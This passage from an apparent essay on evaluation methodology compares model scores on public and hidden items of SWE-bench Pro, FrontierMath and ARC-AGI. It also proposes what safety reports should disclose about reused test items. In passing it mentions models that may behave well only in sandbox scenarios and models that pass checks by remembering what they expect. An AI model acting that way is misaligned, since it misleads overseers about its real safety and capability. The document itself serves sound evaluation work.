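SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, has 731 public tasks, 276 private ones and 858 more that its makers hold back for later analysis. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports scores for two models on both the public and the private tasks.

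| Benchmark and model | Score on more exposed items | Score on less exposed items |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro | 52% | 42% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |

The FrontierMath results show no clear sign of overfitting, but they are too imprecise to detect a moderate amount. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no inflation to 20 points. In Tier 4, both models did better on the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen, perhaps because those problems were easier. The second model's result adds little evidence because both models were tested on the same 48 problems. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with those of companies that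 had no access to the problems. If the hidden problems are easier, every company's models should do better on them by a similar amount.

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's score drops by about three standard errors from the public tasks to the private ones, and Opus 4.1's by nearly two, if we treat the tasks as independent. The drops could be due to distribution shift, contamination or both, because the public tasks come from open-source projects and the private ones from 18 startups' own code. The 858 held-back tasks also come from open-source projects, so they would allow a cleaner comparison, but Scale Labs does not plan to put those results on its public leaderboards.

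Both benchmarks have since lost much of their value for testing leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for a gap between the two sets. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reports that OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the tasks to be broken. In one, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden check expected two. If most of the broken tasks reject correct answers, as this one does, a score well above 70% suggests that models guessed or remembered what the checks expected.

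OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a contaminated test whose tasks were all public, with SWE-bench Pro. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) notes that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some Verified tasks. It uses 100 newly written tasks, keeps 76 of them private and checks the tasks for similarity to 93 public datasets.

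### Why ARC-AGI hides a different kind of item

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize, meant to test how well AI systems learn something new. The nonprofit tested more than 400 people so it could make the public and hidden tasks in the 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, equally difficult. It expected scores on the two kinds of task to differ by less than one point if nobody had overfitted.

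The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that matched hidden tasks are no longer enough. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. The model's score on the hidden tasks will rise even if they all stay secret, because the training puzzles cover the whole population of items the tasks come from. The foundation believes this has happened, on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention the code.

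ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games with no instructions. It has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are designed to use different mechanics from the public games. In an early test, researchers built software to help models play three of the public games, then tried it on others they had not seen. With one of these tools, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. If the hidden games were similar to the public ones, that tool might have looked generally useful.

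Developers of safety evaluations can draw hidden items from the same population as the existing ones or create items of a new kind. Hidden items from the same population would measure adaptive overfitting but miss a model that had learned to behave well only in sandbox scenarios. Items of a new kind could detect this, but a worse score on them might only mean that they are harder. An evaluator who wants to test for both problems needs two hidden sets and should report their results separately.

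Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but in its current testing policy, ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the "semi-private" hidden set it uses for leading models. For ARC-AGI-3, the policy accepts an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. Suppose a system would score 50% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones without overfitting. If overfitting raised its public score to 60%, the two scores would match and the system would pass the check.

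A narrow limit can instead exclude honest systems by chance. ARC-AGI-2 sets the limit at three points, but its semi-private set has only 120 tasks. If those tasks were independent draws, the score of a system that solves half of them would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. An honest system would then fall outside the limit by chance more than half the time.

ARC Prize also restricts how developers use its hidden tasks. Developers may not keep any data from a test, and ARC Prize tells them that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. They can still experiment on the public games. For example, OpenAI found that two settings, which let a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

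Those gains extended beyond the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that features of the same kind raised that model's best score on the semi-private games from 62.7% to 99.9%. Acting on results from reused items can therefore lead to a real improvement, but evaluators need hidden items to confirm that it has. The scores also mean that ARC-AGI-3 is close to saturation about six months after its release, when the best model scored 0.5%.

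### The costs of new and secret items

Secret items are hard for outsiders to check. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The gaps between open and hidden problems described above were measured before this update, so errors may have distorted them. Public items can also be faulty, as in SWE-bench Pro, but anyone can check them.

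A privately run benchmark can still open its methods to scrutiny. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, and to publish its rules for adding and retiring prompts. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's policy, but not each result. Evaluators could also publish each block of gate items after its last use, unless the items are dangerous. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in past results without weakening future tests.

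New test items and new model runs are both expensive. To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, and ten people tried each game, which comes to about $130 a game. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, or at least $300 a game. For tests like this, collecting new baseline answers for every comparison could cost more than checking new items on people. It may be better to run the baseline thoroughly once and correct the threshold.

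A program that generates test items can produce new ones with almost no extra work, but only of the same kind. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has 41 families of engineering problems and can generate new cases in each. It found no sign of contamination, because all three agents it tested did at least as well on new cases as on the public ones.

Some test items can't have leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. All 68 questions in FrontierMath Erdős, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, were unsolved in August 2026, and a computer checks any proof. Each question has this advantage only until someone publishes a solution. Safety scenarios have no real equivalent, since the right behaviour is usually obvious and they test whether the model will choose it.

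Evaluators also need the old items to track change over time, so they cannot just discard them. Instead, they can run both the old and the new model on both the old and new items. For example, this might give the following failure rates.

| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| New model | 12% | 21% |
| Improvement | 8 points | 5 points |

The new model is better than the old one on both sets of items, but the new items are harder. Comparing the new model's 21% on the new items with the old model's published 20% on the old items would therefore wrongly suggest that safety had got slightly worse. The improvement is three points smaller on the new items, which could be a sign of adaptive overfitting. However, with 1,000 items in each set and one answer per item, the standard error of that three-point difference would be about 2.5 points under the earlier assumptions.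 Ten answers per item would reduce it to about 1.4. The comparison would also not detect any overfitting that affected both models equally.

### What a safety report should disclose

Readers can account for reuse only if they know about it. FrontierMath's contributors and the public learned late who had access to the problems, partly because Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI replied in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Epoch AI now states how many problems and solutions OpenAI has. It also reports separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for the rest, so readers can look for an effect of that access.

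A developer's safety report could give four facts about each important test:

- how often the developer ran it, including on versions it did not release
- what the developer changed in response
- which baseline results it reused, and when it collected them
- which items were new when it tested the final model

A short paragraph would be enough to report how test items were reused. For example, a developer might write that it ran the same 1,000 deception scenarios on 14 versions of a model and twice changed the training data after reading the failures. It compared every version with answers collected from the previous model in March. It had allowed itself two attempts at a final test, each on 1,000 new scenarios. The first found four failures, all involving forged approvals, so the developer trained the model further. The second found none.

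With this information, a reader could discount the score on the old scenarios and see that all 14 comparisons depend on one set of baseline answers. They could also calculate a 95% upper bound of about 0.37% for the released model, allowing for both planned attempts. If the developer had reported only the last result, the reader would have calculated 0.3%. If the developer had made ten attempts without disclosing them, the correct bound would have been about 0.53%.

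Developers may be unable to list every change that a result influenced, as the correction from the Claude 4 system card's co-author showed. Counting runs is easier, because software can log each one. An outside evaluator that holds the gate items can keep its own count, so readers would not have to rely on the developer's memory. Developers can publish the number of runs, the date of the baseline and the number of new items without revealing the scenarios or training details.
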